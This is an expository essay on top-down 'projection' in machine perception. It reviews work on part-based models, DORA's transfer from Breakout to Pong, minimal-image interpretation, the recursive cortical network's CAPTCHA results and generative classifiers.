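A bottom-up choice uses only the first column of scores and picks the first blob. With projection, the program also takes into account where a mouth should be, given the eyes and nose. A simple way to do this is to multiply the two scores, and the second blob then wins easily. But if the second blob looked so little like a mouth that its local score fell below about 0.07, the first blob would win. The calculation resembles Bayes' rule in the example of B and 13, with the rest of the face in place of the neighbouring characters.

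The definition is broad enough to also cover a program that keeps both blobs, builds a complete face with each and chooses the better face, because the face's score decides which blob is the mouth. The abstract of the 2022 journal version, reproduced on the University of Surrey's page *Dr Frank Guerin*, calls projection a component of top-down inference, while the preprint's abstract uses the term for that type of inference as a whole.

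Unlike projection, some programs settle on the parts before they consider the whole, because there are too many combinations to check. If an image has 200 patches, there are about 1.55 billion ways to assign four of them to two eyes, a nose and a mouth. A program could shortlist the five patches that look most like each part, which leaves at most 625 combinations. But if the real mouth is in shadow and ranks twelfth, it is left off the shortlist and no later step can recover it.

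Projection avoids this problem by using the eyes to predict the position and size of the mouth. The program then checks only the patches near that position, including the one that ranked twelfth. This shortens the search and lets the program find a part even when it looks poor. But projection works only if the starting parts are right. A program that mistook two coat buttons for eyes would look for the mouth in the wrong place.

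### Attention, symbols and network weights

Some top-down effects, such as attention, don't involve projection. Attention makes some features count for more but doesn't assign them to parts of a concept. For example, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* that an animal looking for red berries may do better if its visual system responds more strongly to red.

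An expectation can also make a concept more probable without affecting its parts. In another of van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's examples, people who ring the bell at their mother's house expect her to open the door. That expectation is a prior, and it leads to projection only if a model of her face then helps determine which shadow behind the glass is her mouth. Many of the effects that Firestone and Scholl disputed, such as hills looking steeper to someone with a heavy backpack, don't involve projection either.

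Older AI programs instead treated concepts as symbols that either apply to an object or don't. Such a program might store the rule that a hammer can drive a nail, but it couldn't apply the rule if the only heavy object available were labeled "frying pan". A programmer could add rules for frying pans, stones and full tins, but the list would never be complete.

On a University of Aberdeen page, Guerin calls classical approaches rigid and brittle, and contrasts them with how flexibly people use the concept of a container. People apply it to cups, bags and buildings, and also to political parties and efforts to contain a disease. They also adapt the associated actions, as when they speak of breaching a quarantine.

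A neural network is less rigid than a set of symbols, because its output can change gradually as an object looks less like a typical hammer. But training spreads information about handles and heads across many parameters that also serve other purposes, so the network has no separate description of a hammer to fit to a frying pan. This may make transfer harder, but it doesn't always prevent it. In the flower experiment, GPT-6 Astra used a robot's spare arm to get a view of the vase, although nobody had given it an explicit model of an arm's other possible uses.

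### Cliffs, frying pans and pizza boxes

Projection is conventional when a concept fits something people would normally place in its category, such as a badly lit face. It is novel when the concept fits something outside that category. Guerin's examples include a face seen in a cliff, a frying pan used as a hammer, and a skill for emptying a cereal box applied to a pizza box.

Two hollows in the cliff might serve as the eyes and a ledge as the mouth. They don't look much like real eyes or a real mouth, so the match depends mainly on their arrangement. The mapping only pairs rocks with facial features, and the viewer, who knows the cliff isn't an actual face, still has to judge what follows from it. A climber might say "the path starts below the nose", but wouldn't conclude that the cliff can speak.

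When a frying pan is used as a hammer, its handle corresponds to the hammer's handle and its base to the head. A useful model would check that the object has something to grip and a hard, heavy surface far enough from the grip to swing. A cast-iron pan meets these requirements. A glass dish with a handle may have almost the same shape but would shatter, so a model that scored only shape could wrongly recommend it.

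Guerin had worked on substitute tools before writing *Projection*. According to the University of Surrey's summary, Abelha, Guerin and Schoeler wrote simple models of known tools by hand in 2016, using a few adjustable solid shapes and the relations among them. Their program fitted these models to three-dimensional scans of unfamiliar objects and scored each object. The task determined how closely each part had to match, so a good substitute could look quite different from the original tool. The program also used bottom-up information, first dividing the scan into pieces and then using them to decide which sizes to consider for each part. Because it used only the scans, it could not directly tell cast iron from glass.

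For the boxes, the model has to describe a movement. To get cereal out, a person tips the box until the opening is lower than the contents. A robot that stored this skill as a fixed sequence of joint angles might turn a pizza box almost upside down.

The robot could instead store the skill as a relation among a container, its opening, its contents and a place for them to land. Tilting has to create a downhill path from the contents through the opening to the landing place. In a pizza box with one side open, the opening is wide and the contents are a single flat piece, so a gentle slope may be enough. The same model then produces a different movement. But it doesn't include that melted cheese sticks to cardboard, so the robot would also need to know this or discover it by trying.

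A 2019 study by Gajewski, Guerin, Indurkhya and others took a similar approach to scraping, cutting and scooping. The researchers described each skill in a general form with open parameters. For each new tool, the robot's perception program identified the working parts and filled in the parameters. The researchers tested the approach in simulation and tried selected examples on a real robot.

Other systems combine a mapping with a plan. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022) describes AILEEN, a program that compares stored concepts with the current scene. For an action, its memory returns the facts that must be true in the next state, and the program plans how to make them true. If the concept includes an object with no counterpart in the scene, AILEEN creates a placeholder for it.

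The closest recent evidence on the box example comes from *Analytic Concept-Centric Memory for Agentic Embodied Manipulation* (2026). It tested a memory of concepts, each with a template of its parts and instructions for handling them, on simulated objects with moving parts. When transferring to a different category of object, the system had a higher success rate than earlier methods, by 8.1 percentage points on washing machines, 3.1 on kitchen pots and 10.6 on safes. The comparison also included a memory that stored categories and possible uses but no templates of parts. The gains suggest that the templates help, but the categories had similar parts and movements, so the transfer was a smaller step than from a hammer to a frying pan.

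A robot can also learn correspondences without such templates. *AR-VRM* (2025) describes a model that learns a map from points tracked on people in videos to a robot's actions. Relevant human demonstrations helped it generalise to new instructions. This result supports the use of analogy in robotics, but it doesn't show that the analogy needs an explicit model, because the map is inside a network.

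Guerin's later publications on the University of Surrey's list mostly concern language models and learning from video, not a general system for projection. One study, listed without a date, comes close to the original idea. Its method divides a video into phases and looks for specific relations between hands and objects, such as an object entering the mouth of a container. On a difficult subset of a standard dataset, the method was more robust than the neural networks the researchers compared it with.

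### The argument for projection

Guerin argues that AI systems have knowledge they can't apply when the situation changes. To apply it, they must find a mapping between a model and the data, and a purely bottom-up search misses good mappings. The models also need parts like the ones people recognise, so that they can fit new cases. A system that has such models and can project them should therefore be able to use its knowledge more widely.

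Some failures happen because a system doesn't use knowledge it already has. EmbodiedRSI improved a robot's performance on new combinations of skills by changing its harness, without changing its model's parameters. But missing knowledge also causes failures, and projection can't supply a distinction that the system has never learned. The general-purpose models that could find a cell nucleus but not identify its type probably needed more expertise in pathology.

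If "mapping" means any connection between knowledge and data, the claim about mappings is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specifically support models with parts. Guerin needs a narrower sense, in which pieces of data are matched to parts of a concept, and in that sense the claim has exceptions. For example, people can smell that milk has gone off without doing any such matching. Parts matter most when the answer depends on how they are related, as it does for faces and many tools.

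Bottom-up search can also improve with training. In the LAION-C experiment, extra training on altered images made one network much better at recognising pictures covered with stickers, without a separate procedure for projecting concepts. Guerin could reasonably reply that this training showed the network altered images in advance, while projection is meant to help with changes nobody prepared for. Still, the experiment shows that a missed mapping doesn't by itself prove that a system needs a new kind of inference.

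The same experiment gives reason to doubt that parts must always be human-like. The best models beat the best person on several image alterations, but models and people tended to fail on different images, which suggests that they used different features. The case for human-like parts is stronger for tools, because what a tool can do depends on its physical parts. A substitute for a hammer needs something to hold and something to strike with, whatever features a network uses to recognise hammers.

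Representing properties separately can also help a system handle new combinations of them. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-domain Generalization*, cite a network that had learned to judge whether objects in a picture were the same. It had seen squares and the colour cyan, but never cyan squares, and its accuracy fell to chance on such unseen combinations. A system that represented sameness independently of shape and colour should be able to apply it to the new squares. This was a specialised network from several years ago, so its failure doesn't show that current general-purpose models have the same weakness.

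### What a feedforward network can do

A more fundamental objection is that projection may not require top-down connections. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain that any network with loops can be converted into an equivalent feedforward network if it runs for a limited number of steps. Suppose a network has three layers, with feedback from higher layers to lower ones, and runs for three steps. Making one copy of the three layers for each step gives nine layers, and each feedback connection becomes a forward connection from one copy to the next. The resulting network produces the same output, but information in it only moves forward.

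Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call this conversion trivial when the top-down influence takes only two sweeps, one down through the layers and one up. A feedforward network could therefore solve the mouth problem. Its early layers would detect the eyes and nose, later layers would estimate where the mouth should be, and the last layers would rescore the two blobs.

This shows that projection doesn't need feedback wiring, but it doesn't make projection unnecessary. In the feedforward version, the arrangement of the face still helps to choose the mouth, which is all that Guerin's definition requires. An ordinary network may even have learned to do something similar without being designed to. To find out, researchers would have to examine how the network chooses parts, not just a diagram of its connections.

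In practice, unrolling can make a network too deep to build or train with the available hardware, as Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note. If the three-layer network needed 100 steps, its unrolled version would have 300 layers. A feedforward network also has a fixed depth, while a network with loops can stop early on an easy image and continue on a hard one. No feedforward network of finite depth can exactly reproduce a network with loops that processes a stream of images indefinitely.

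It is less clear how much these differences matter for recognising a single image. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite experiments on residual networks, a common type of deep feedforward network. When researchers forced different layers to use identical connections, as if the network were repeating the same step, it performed about as well with far fewer parameters. In another study they cite, a network with loops was about as accurate as feedforward networks using the same amount of computation. Its advantage was that a single network could trade speed for accuracy.

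Large language models also have a kind of feedback loop, since each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. They can propose an interpretation in writing, check it and revise it, even if each pass through the network only goes forward.

### From Breakout to Pong

Doumas and colleagues tested whether representing relations explicitly would let a system transfer a strategy from one video game to another. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle left and right to bounce a ball towards a wall of bricks. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down, and the player tries to get the ball past an opponent. The games look different, but in both the player has to keep the paddle in line with the ball.

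The DORA model represents relations separately from the objects they relate. It represents "the ball is right of the paddle" by firing the units for "further right" close in time to the units for the ball, and the units for "further left" close in time to those for the paddle. If the two objects change places, the same units fire in different pairs. "Right of" therefore keeps the same meaning whatever objects it relates.

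DORA can learn such relations without labels by comparing examples and keeping the features they share (Martin and Doumas, 2018, *Predicate learning in neural systems*). By comparing many pairs of objects in which one is further right, it gradually separates the idea of being further right from the particular objects and positions. In one experiment by Doumas and colleagues, DORA was given only the absolute sizes and positions of shapes in 150 displays. Within 1,000 learning trials, it had learned all 15 relations the researchers were looking for, such as "wider" and "above". With ten times as many dimensions to learn about, it needed about ten times as many trials.

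This partly answers the objection that a system needs good models before it can project them. But the researchers gave DORA a program that found the objects and measured their positions, and a mechanism for detecting which of two quantities was larger. Learning the parts of a face or a tool from raw images would be much harder.

For the video games, DORA first learned relations from the screens of 250 games of Breakout played at random. It then played another 1,000 games and learned which moves earned points. One of the resulting rules was, in effect, "if the ball is right of the paddle, move right". When DORA switched to Pong, it matched "move up" to "move right", because both increase the paddle's position along a dimension. It then inferred the rest of the rule, that it should move up when the ball was above the paddle.

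Pairing "right" with "down" instead of "up" throughout would give the rule "if the ball is below the paddle, move down", which works equally well. The mapping only needs to treat the ball's position and the paddle's movement consistently.

After learning Breakout, DORA played Pong well from its first game. Four comparison networks had learned Breakout from between 4,002 and 31,003 games, but they scored zero in their first 100 games of Pong. Three of them received the same information about objects and positions as DORA. In a small study, people who played one of the games for 50 minutes and then the other for 10 also carried skill from the first to the second.

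Doumas and colleagues then disrupted the timing that DORA uses to connect objects with relations. When they did this after DORA had learned Breakout, it could no longer transfer its knowledge to Pong. DORA therefore depends on these connections, but another system might achieve the same result differently.

DORA had important help from the researchers, who chose the relations it would use in Breakout: whether the ball was to the left of the paddle, to its right or in line with it, and how the ball had moved sideways since the previous moment. The comparison networks had to learn what mattered without this help. Each relation has three possible values, so DORA had to learn what to do in at most nine situations. Ten more relations with three values each would raise that to 531,441. Doumas and colleagues acknowledge that a complete account would have to explain how a system selects the relevant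 relations from a large set.

The systems were also tested on Breakout again after Pong. DORA returned to it without difficulty, while the other networks played it very badly. The test gave DORA an advantage, because it had played Pong without changing what it had already learned, whereas the others had been retrained on Pong and could have overwritten their old skill.

These experiments test only part of Guerin's idea. A separate program had already picked out the paddle and ball from the image, so DORA didn't use the game's structure to decide which pixels belonged together. It did use relations to choose between possible matches. In another experiment, DORA received pairs of objects whose appearance suggested one match and whose roles suggested another. If a cat chases a mouse in one scene and a mouse chases a cat in the other, the two chasers correspond by role even though they look different.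 DORA matched objects by their roles in all 100 trials. Similarly, in the example of the two blobs, the arrangement of the face outweighed the appearance of the mouth.

### False matches and the choice of concept

A system that is good at finding faces in difficult images may also find faces that aren't there. Suppose a random group of patches passes as a face once in 10,000 attempts. A system that checks 1,000 positions at ten different sizes makes 10,000 attempts per image. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 63% chance of finding at least one false face in an image that contains none. If it tries 100 concepts with the same error rate, it will find about 100 false matches per image on average.

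Requiring a higher score would remove many false matches, such as a face seen in a cliff, but it would also reject some of the dim or partly hidden faces that projection was meant to find. Comparing rival explanations may work better. A model of weathered rock explains the whole cliff, while a model of a face explains only a few marks on it. The acceptable error rate depends on how the system will use the match. Seeing a face in a cliff is harmless, but a robot that mistakes a glass dish for a hammer could injure someone.

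Trying fewer concepts would also reduce false matches, but the system would then need a way to choose which ones to try. Guerin leaves this problem open, and it mostly doesn't arise in the experiments. DORA had learned only one game before it played Pong, and the program that looked for substitute tools was given the task in advance.

Choosing the right concept can be the hardest step for people too. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students could map the fortress story onto the tumour problem after a hint, but few thought to try it without one.

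A goal can narrow the choice. Someone who needs to drive in a nail will probably think of a hammer, and can then look around for something with the right parts. But the students trying to destroy the tumour also had a clear goal, and most of them still didn't think of the fortress.

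## Top-down model fitting in computer vision

Some computer vision systems choose which concepts to try with a fast bottom-up pass that picks out a few candidates. A top-down step then fits a model of each candidate to the image. Guerin cites three such systems as existing examples of projection. One finds the parts of objects, one interprets tiny image patches, and one reads distorted text.

### One pass up, one pass down

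In *Image interpretation by a single bottom-up top-down cycle*, Epshtein, Lifshitz and Ullman (2008) argued that a part of an object is often ambiguous until the viewer has found the whole. This was their objection to the many models of the visual cortex that detect an object's parts first and the whole object afterwards. Their system represents an object as a tree of image fragments. For a face, the top of the tree is the whole face, the next level contains fragments such as an eye or a mouth, and the lowest level contains simple edges and corners.

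Ullman and Epshtein (2006) had already worked out how to learn such a tree, in *Visual Classification by a Hierarchy of Extended Fragments*. Their program cuts tens of thousands of fragments out of training photographs and keeps those with the most mutual information about whether an image contains the object:

I(F; C) = Σ p(*f*, *c*) log₂ [p(*f*, *c*) / (p(*f*) p(*c*))]

Here *f* records whether the fragment appears in an image, *c* records whether the object does, and the sum runs over the four combinations. Suppose half the images contain a face. A short edge that appears in every face and in 90% of the other images carries 0.05 bits of information about faces. A crop of one person's entire face, which matches 10% of faces and nothing else, also carries 0.05 bits. A fragment with an eye and an eyebrow might appear in 80% of faces and 10% of other images. It would carry 0.40 bits, so the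 program would choose it. The program then uses the same test to break each chosen fragment into smaller ones, and learns how far each piece may lie from its expected position.

To interpret a new image, the program compares only the smallest fragments with it directly. For every possible position of a larger fragment, it finds the best match for each piece near the expected place, adds up the weighted matches and passes the total upwards. The total at the top determines whether the image contains a face, and where. On the way up, however, the program may have matched an eye to an earring. The downward pass starts from the chosen position of the face and picks, for each fragment, the best match that is consistent with the position of the larger fragment it belongs to. This moves the match for the eye from the earring to a fainter patch in the right place.

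One pass in each direction is enough because the fragments form a tree, so each one affects the rest only through the fragment directly above it. For the same reason, the total for the whole face is final when the upward pass ends, so the downward pass can correct the locations of the parts but can't change the decision about whether a face is present.

*Semantic Hierarchies for Recognizing Objects and Parts* (Epshtein and Ullman, 2007) described a related system that also stored several appearances of each part, such as an open and a closed eye. It substantially improved recognition of both objects and parts. If its tree worked the same way, the gain for whole objects came from the richer description of the parts, and the downward pass could have helped only with locating the parts.

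### The smallest patch people can recognise

A decade later, *Full interpretation of minimal images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017) presented a system for image patches so small that every detail matters. The patches came from an earlier experiment by Ullman, Harari and others, which Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology* also describes. The researchers showed people online a patch from a photograph of, say, a horse or a ship. If people recognised it, the researchers made five slightly reduced versions, four by cropping 20% at one of the corners and one by lowering the resolution by 20%. They kept reducing the patch until fewer than half the viewers could recognise any of the five versions. The last recognisable patch is called a minimal image.

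Each viewer saw only one patch from any photograph, so that seeing a larger patch could not help them recognise a smaller one, and so the experiment needed more than 15,000 people. Minimal images were about 15 pixels across on average. Removing one more strip of pixels could cut the share of people who recognised a patch from over 90% to under 15%. People who recognised a minimal image could also name its parts, about eight on average. Ben-Yosef and colleagues concluded that recognising such a patch and identifying its parts go together, and they designed their model to do both.

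The model of a horse's head, for instance, contains a point for the eye, contours for the mane and jaw, and regions for the ear and mouth. People marked these parts by hand in 120 example images. The model also contains relations, such as one contour running parallel to another, two contours joining, or a point lying inside a region. The researchers took candidate relations from studies of human vision and kept those that measurably helped the program tell real examples from false ones.

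The system interprets a new patch in four steps:

1. A convolutional network (CNN) proposes that the patch contains a horse's head.
2. The program detects edges, joins them into contours, and lists several candidates for each part in the horse-head model.
3. It tries different combinations of candidates and computes, for each combination, the relations that the model calls for.
4. A classifier scores each combination. The best one becomes the interpretation, and its score determines whether the program accepts the CNN's proposal.

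The third step is practical only because the proposal comes first. The most useful relations differ between kinds of object. For example, a tie's edges should end at the knot, while a bicycle's tubes should be parallel. Some relations take a lot of computation, and checking all of them for every object a patch might show would be wasteful.

### Testing the second look

Ben-Yosef and colleagues tested whether this second look improved on the CNN's first guess. They gave the CNN 120 real horse-head patches and 200,000 patches from other images, and set its threshold low enough to accept all 120. It also accepted 1,943 of the others. They then compared how well each system ranked the real horse heads above the false ones, using average precision, on which a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.06. The CNN scored 0.78 and the interpretation model 0.87.

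The false patches in this test were all ones the CNN had failed to reject, so the test left out any patch that would have fooled the interpretation model but not the CNN. The result is good evidence that a top-down check adds something to a bottom-up guess, but we can't tell from it whether the check alone would beat a CNN.

Another experiment tested whether the systems shared people's sudden failure to recognise a minimal image when it shrinks. The researchers set each system's threshold so that it accepted about as many minimal images as people recognised, then counted how many reduced versions still passed. The table shows the fall in recognition in percentage points.

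| | Horse's head | Man in a suit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 74 |
| Interpretation model | 75 | 76 |
| CNN | 20 | 37 |

The match with people is striking, but some resemblance was likely because the researchers had used pairs of minimal and reduced images to choose the model's relations. They measured the match on new images, though only 12 minimal and 20 reduced ones for each category. The sharp fall suggests that the model relies on the same details as people do. It is not an advantage in itself, since the reduced patches still came from horses and a system that recognised them would be doing better than people.

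A further experiment supports this more directly. The researchers turned minimal images into simple sketches that people could still recognise, then altered one relation at a time. The model had predicted which changes would matter. Removing the sharp corners of a tie's knot, for example, lowered recognition by an average of 41 percentage points across five pairs of sketches.

The interpretation model could also detect horse heads where there were none. Guerin reproduces an image in which it fitted the mane, ear and jaw to a man-made object. Ben-Yosef and colleagues treated such cases as errors and added relations to exclude them, such as a penalty for contours too straight to belong to an animal. Guerin regards the same behaviour as novel projection and points out that a program could allow it on purpose. The fitting procedure is the same either way, so whether the result is a mistake or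 an analogy depends only on how it is used.

### From parts of objects to people interacting

Fine details matter even more for recognising what people are doing. Whether someone is petting or feeding a horse depends on exactly where the hand touches its muzzle. A man with his hand near his collar is adjusting his tie only if the hand touches the knot. *Image interpretation above and below the object level* (Ben-Yosef and Ullman, 2018) extended the approach to such relations, including interactions between two people, such as hugging and shaking hands. To recognise a hug, the program searches for one person's hand and the other's back and checks their relative positions. This helps distinguish a hug from a fight, which can have a similar outline.

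Guerin reports that the system reached a precision of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a deep CNN trained on the same examples. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so one in five of the system's detections was wrong, compared with nearly one in three of the CNN's.

### Letters and false letters

The recursive cortical network (RCN) applies the idea to a whole scene with several overlapping objects. George and colleagues (2017) developed it at Vicarious, a start-up, and described it in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. They tested it on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. At the time, many CAPTCHAs consisted of distorted, crowded letters.

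RCN is a generative model of letters that describes each letter as a hierarchy. Short pieces of contour form lines and corners, which in turn form a whole letter such as A. Lateral connections between neighbouring pieces keep the contours smooth, so the letter can bend without its contours breaking. RCN also represents an object's outline separately from its surface, which makes it less prone to the texture shortcut that ImageNet networks learned.

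A forward pass proposes letters that might be present, and a backward pass tests each proposal against the image. The calculation uses belief propagation, in which each node of the network sends its neighbours numbers that summarise how well its possible states fit the evidence so far. The neighbours then update their probabilities and send out new numbers. In a tree like Epshtein's, one pass up and one down would give the exact answer. RCN's answer is approximate because its lateral connections create loops, which can carry evidence back to the node it came from.

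Guerin gives the example of an overlapping A and K. The right leg of the A and the upright of the K can meet at the bottom and look like a V, so the forward pass proposes all three letters. A program that evaluated each letter separately might keep the V. RCN instead looks for a set of letters that together account for the image.

As a simplified example, suppose each letter in an explanation multiplies the explanation's score by 0.1, and each unexplained stroke multiplies it by 0.01. The A and the K have three strokes each.

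| Explanation | Unexplained strokes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and K | 0 | 0.01 |
| A, K and V | 0 | 0.001 |
| A and V | 2 | 0.000001 |
| V alone | 4 | 0.000000001 |

The A and K alone are the better explanation, because the V accounts for nothing new and adding it makes the explanation ten times less probable. This is an example of explaining away, in which evidence stops supporting one cause once other causes account for it. The same reasoning lets a doctor who finds a broken bone stop looking for another cause of the pain. It also gives RCN some protection against false matches like the face in the cliff.

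### Accuracy and letter spacing

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that a single RCN model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's CAPTCHAs, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A version tuned to a single style solved up to 90%. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA ineffective if a program can solve it 1% of the time. People solved 87.4% of the reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science's *BRIEF* (2017). One wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong, so RCN must have been much more accurate on single letters. At 95% per letter, a program gets an eight-letter string right 66% of the time.

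For reCAPTCHA, RCN needed only five clean, undistorted training examples of each character, as GI-Radar reports. The CNN it was compared with reached 89.9% but needed 2.3 million training images of actual CAPTCHA strings. George and colleagues put the difference in training data at 50,000-fold, but the ratio depends on what one counts. Five examples of each upper- and lower-case letter would make 260, and 2.3 million is about 9,000 times that, though each CAPTCHA image contains several letters.

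The CNN's accuracy also fell severely when the letters moved slightly further apart, while RCN's did not. Extra space makes the task easier for a person, and it should help RCN too, because RCN has a separate model of each letter and can fit it wherever the letter is. The CNN had learned to read whole strings at their usual spacing. Vicarious made its own images for this test so that only the spacing varied.

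RCN had a smaller but still large advantage on photographs of text in ordinary scenes, such as shop signs. George and colleagues report that it outperformed deep networks on a difficult benchmark of such photographs with 300 times less training data.

### Whether the gain came from the top-down pass

Unlike an ordinary CNN, all three systems have explicit parts and relations, and they use the whole to help choose the parts. If they score better than a CNN, either difference could be the reason.

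Ullman and Epshtein isolated the effect of structure by matching 150 fragments of faces, cows and aeroplanes both whole and split into pieces that could move a little. Splitting the fragments once increased their information about the object by an average of 46.6%, and splitting them further added another 10%. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors in size and position, the full hierarchy of pieces lost 10.8% of its information, while the whole fragments lost 35.3%. The program classified objects with an upward pass alone, so these gains came from the structure and not from top-down inference.

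The hierarchy's structure also had to suit the object. When the researchers arranged the pieces on a regular grid instead of letting the program learn their positions, information fell by an average of 43%.

Ben-Yosef and colleagues ran a similar comparison, using the same search for two versions of their model. One version used only basic relations, which cover the position and local appearance of the parts. The full version added relations such as parallel lines, joined contours and containment. They scored each version by how much its parts overlapped with those a person had marked, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

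| | Basic relations | Full set of relations | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Man in a suit | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Bicycle | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Both versions fitted a model from the top down, so the improvement came from what the model contained. The extra labels don't explain it, because a standard image-segmentation network trained to find the same parts had accuracy closer to the basic version's. The researchers thought that networks with feedback and memory might do better.

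This evidence favours structure, but it doesn't make the top-down step redundant. The elaborate relations are practical to compute only because the program is already testing a particular candidate and can ignore relations that matter for other objects. RCN rejects the false V by comparing complete explanations of the image, which can't be done by scoring each letter separately.

*Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* comes closer to isolating the influence of the whole object. It started with a CNN that detected parts from their local appearance, then added information about the object each part belonged to, including its class, overall appearance and where its parts usually lie. On 16 kinds of object, mean average precision rose by five percentage points. Information about the whole object therefore helps even a fairly ordinary network find its parts, though modestly.

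Vicarious itself gives much of the credit to RCN's built-in "scaffolding", which networks that learn from scratch lack. RCN didn't have to discover that images contain separate objects with outlines and surfaces, because its designers had built that in, as they argue evolution did for the human brain. The 50,000-fold difference is therefore between a system with a great deal of prior knowledge about shapes and one with very little. It shows how valuable such knowledge is, but not that a system must apply it from the top down.

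### How strong the comparison networks were

On familiar material in the CAPTCHA test, the CNN scored 89.9%, well above RCN's 66.6% and about equal to RCN's best result when tuned to one style. Vicarious cites a design that Goodfellow and colleagues developed to read house numbers in street photographs. That design was among the strongest text readers of the period.

*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes ordinary networks that learned to read CAPTCHAs from artificial examples. The researchers wrote a program that imitated each style of CAPTCHA, then trained a separate network for each style on the images it generated. The networks were fast and extremely accurate but brittle. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the program's assumptions and the images the networks were later given, which is a simple kind of distribution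 shift. The obvious remedy was to improve the program, and doing so made the networks more robust.

On this account, both approaches depend on a generative model of letters. RCN uses its model while reading, whereas the rival approach uses one to produce training images, so that its network has been trained on the variations before it processes a real CAPTCHA. If developers can foresee that letter spacing will vary, they can vary it in the generator with little effort. RCN's method has a clearer advantage when examples are scarce or nobody foresaw the change.

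The networks in the minimal-image experiments are harder to judge. Ben-Yosef and colleagues used a 19-layer CNN, then a standard choice, and adapted it to small patches. But their interpretation model learned from images in which people had marked every contour, while the CNN learned only from labels showing which patches contained a horse's head. Networks have also improved a great deal since then, as their results on altered images show, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.87 is weak evidence about current systems.

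### What became of CAPTCHAs

Vicarious first announced in 2013 that it could solve CAPTCHAs, but it did not publish its method. Outside researchers were cautious. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, one called it "probably a pretty good advance" but wanted to know more. George replied that writing papers would constrain the company's long-term work. According to Live Science, the full paper came out in 2017 after critics asked for a peer-reviewed account.

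By then, networks with enough training data could already read distorted text. *The Surprising Secrets Behind Those CAPTCHA Images* reports that Google found in 2014 that AI could solve even the most difficult variant with 99.8% accuracy. RCN's achievement was therefore to defeat text CAPTCHAs after a handful of clean examples, rather than to be the first program to defeat them.

Websites then moved to other kinds of test. Some ask visitors to click on pictures that contain, say, a street sign, and also track how they move the mouse and where they click. Whether an AI agent passes depends partly on how closely its movements resemble a person's, so CAPTCHAs no longer measure visual recognition alone. For current multimodal models, better measures include the hard recognition benchmarks on which GPT-6 Astra still did worse than people.

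Vicarious later became part of Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, and George moved to Google DeepMind. Most computer vision researchers instead trained larger networks on more data. When Guerin surveyed the field in 2021, top-down methods were still rare.

### From fitting parts to giving instructions

Ullman continued to work on top-down vision but changed what the downward pass does. *Image interpretation by iterative bottom-up top-down processing* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for whole scenes that contain people, objects and relations between them. A scene has far too many possible relations to extract at once, so the model works through it in repeated cycles.

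Each cycle has three components. A bottom-up network extracts a selected part of the scene, such as one person or one property. A second component, which the researchers call cognitive augmentation, adds relevant stored knowledge that isn't visible in the image and chooses the next task. It sends this task as an instruction to a top-down network, which guides the bottom-up network through it. To work out what someone is drinking, for example, such a system could locate the person, follow an instruction to find what is in their hand, and then identify the object.

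Ullman and colleagues report that the model generalises to combinations that were absent from its training. The separate instruction may be part of the reason, because a network that has learned to find each kind of object and check each property could handle a new pairing by following both parts of the instruction. This is compositional generalisation, so it doesn't show whether the model could handle an altered image style or an object it had never learned.

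Epshtein's downward pass corrected the position of each part, and Ben-Yosef's top-down search matched contours to a model that a person could read. In the 2021 model, both directions are learned networks, and the downward one mainly controls where to look and what to look for. By Guerin's definition, this is attention unless the instruction also helps decide which pieces of the image count as parts of a concept. The 2021 model needs less hand-built structure than the earlier two, but it is harder to tell from its behaviour whether it is fitting a concept or only directing attention.

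## Neural networks that use generation and feedback

The recursive cortical network could read crowded letters partly because its designers built in a description of how contours form objects. Hand-built descriptions take a lot of work to extend to other kinds of object, so many researchers have tried to learn top-down inference from data instead. One approach learns a generative model of each class and tests which class best explains the input. Another adds feedback to a neural network so that higher layers can influence lower ones.

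Both approaches usually require more computation per input than an ordinary network, and many systems that use them also have more parameters. Either difference could improve a score, so the most useful experiments match computation and parameter count as closely as possible.

### Testing each class against the input

Running a generative model in reverse to find the causes of an input is called analysis by synthesis. A generative classifier does this in a very simple form, because the only cause it searches for is the class. It learns p(*x* | *y*), the probability of an input *x* given a class *y*, and chooses the class with the highest value of:

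p(*x* | *y*) p(*y*)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the class as the concept. The classifier works from the top down, since it starts from each candidate class and checks that class against the input. But it doesn't usually perform projection in Guerin's sense, because it has no explicit list of parts to match.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from two standard types of generative model. For text they used a small language model, which predicts each word from the words before it. They started every training text with a marker for its class, so the model learned how probable each word is in a toxic comment and in a harmless one. To classify a new comment, the program runs the model once with each marker and multiplies the word probabilities from each run. Suppose the words in a three-word comment have probabilities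 of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 after the "toxic" marker, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02 after the "harmless" marker. The products are 0.001 and 0.0002, so the comment is five times as probable if it is toxic.

The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. The program adds random noise to a photograph, gives the network the noisy photograph and a possible class, and measures how accurately the network predicts the added noise. In most of the image tests, it repeats this with 100 samples of noise for each class, then chooses the class with the smallest average error. The program uses this error as a substitute for the likelihood, which a diffusion model can't calculate exactly in a single pass.

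A discriminative classifier can stop learning too early. If grass alone lets it label most cows correctly and confidently, its error on those photographs is close to zero, so further training on them hardly changes its parameters. The remaining errors come from a few unusual photographs, such as cows on beaches, which a large network can memorise. A generative model has to account for the whole image, including the cow's legs and horns, even when the grass is enough to label it.

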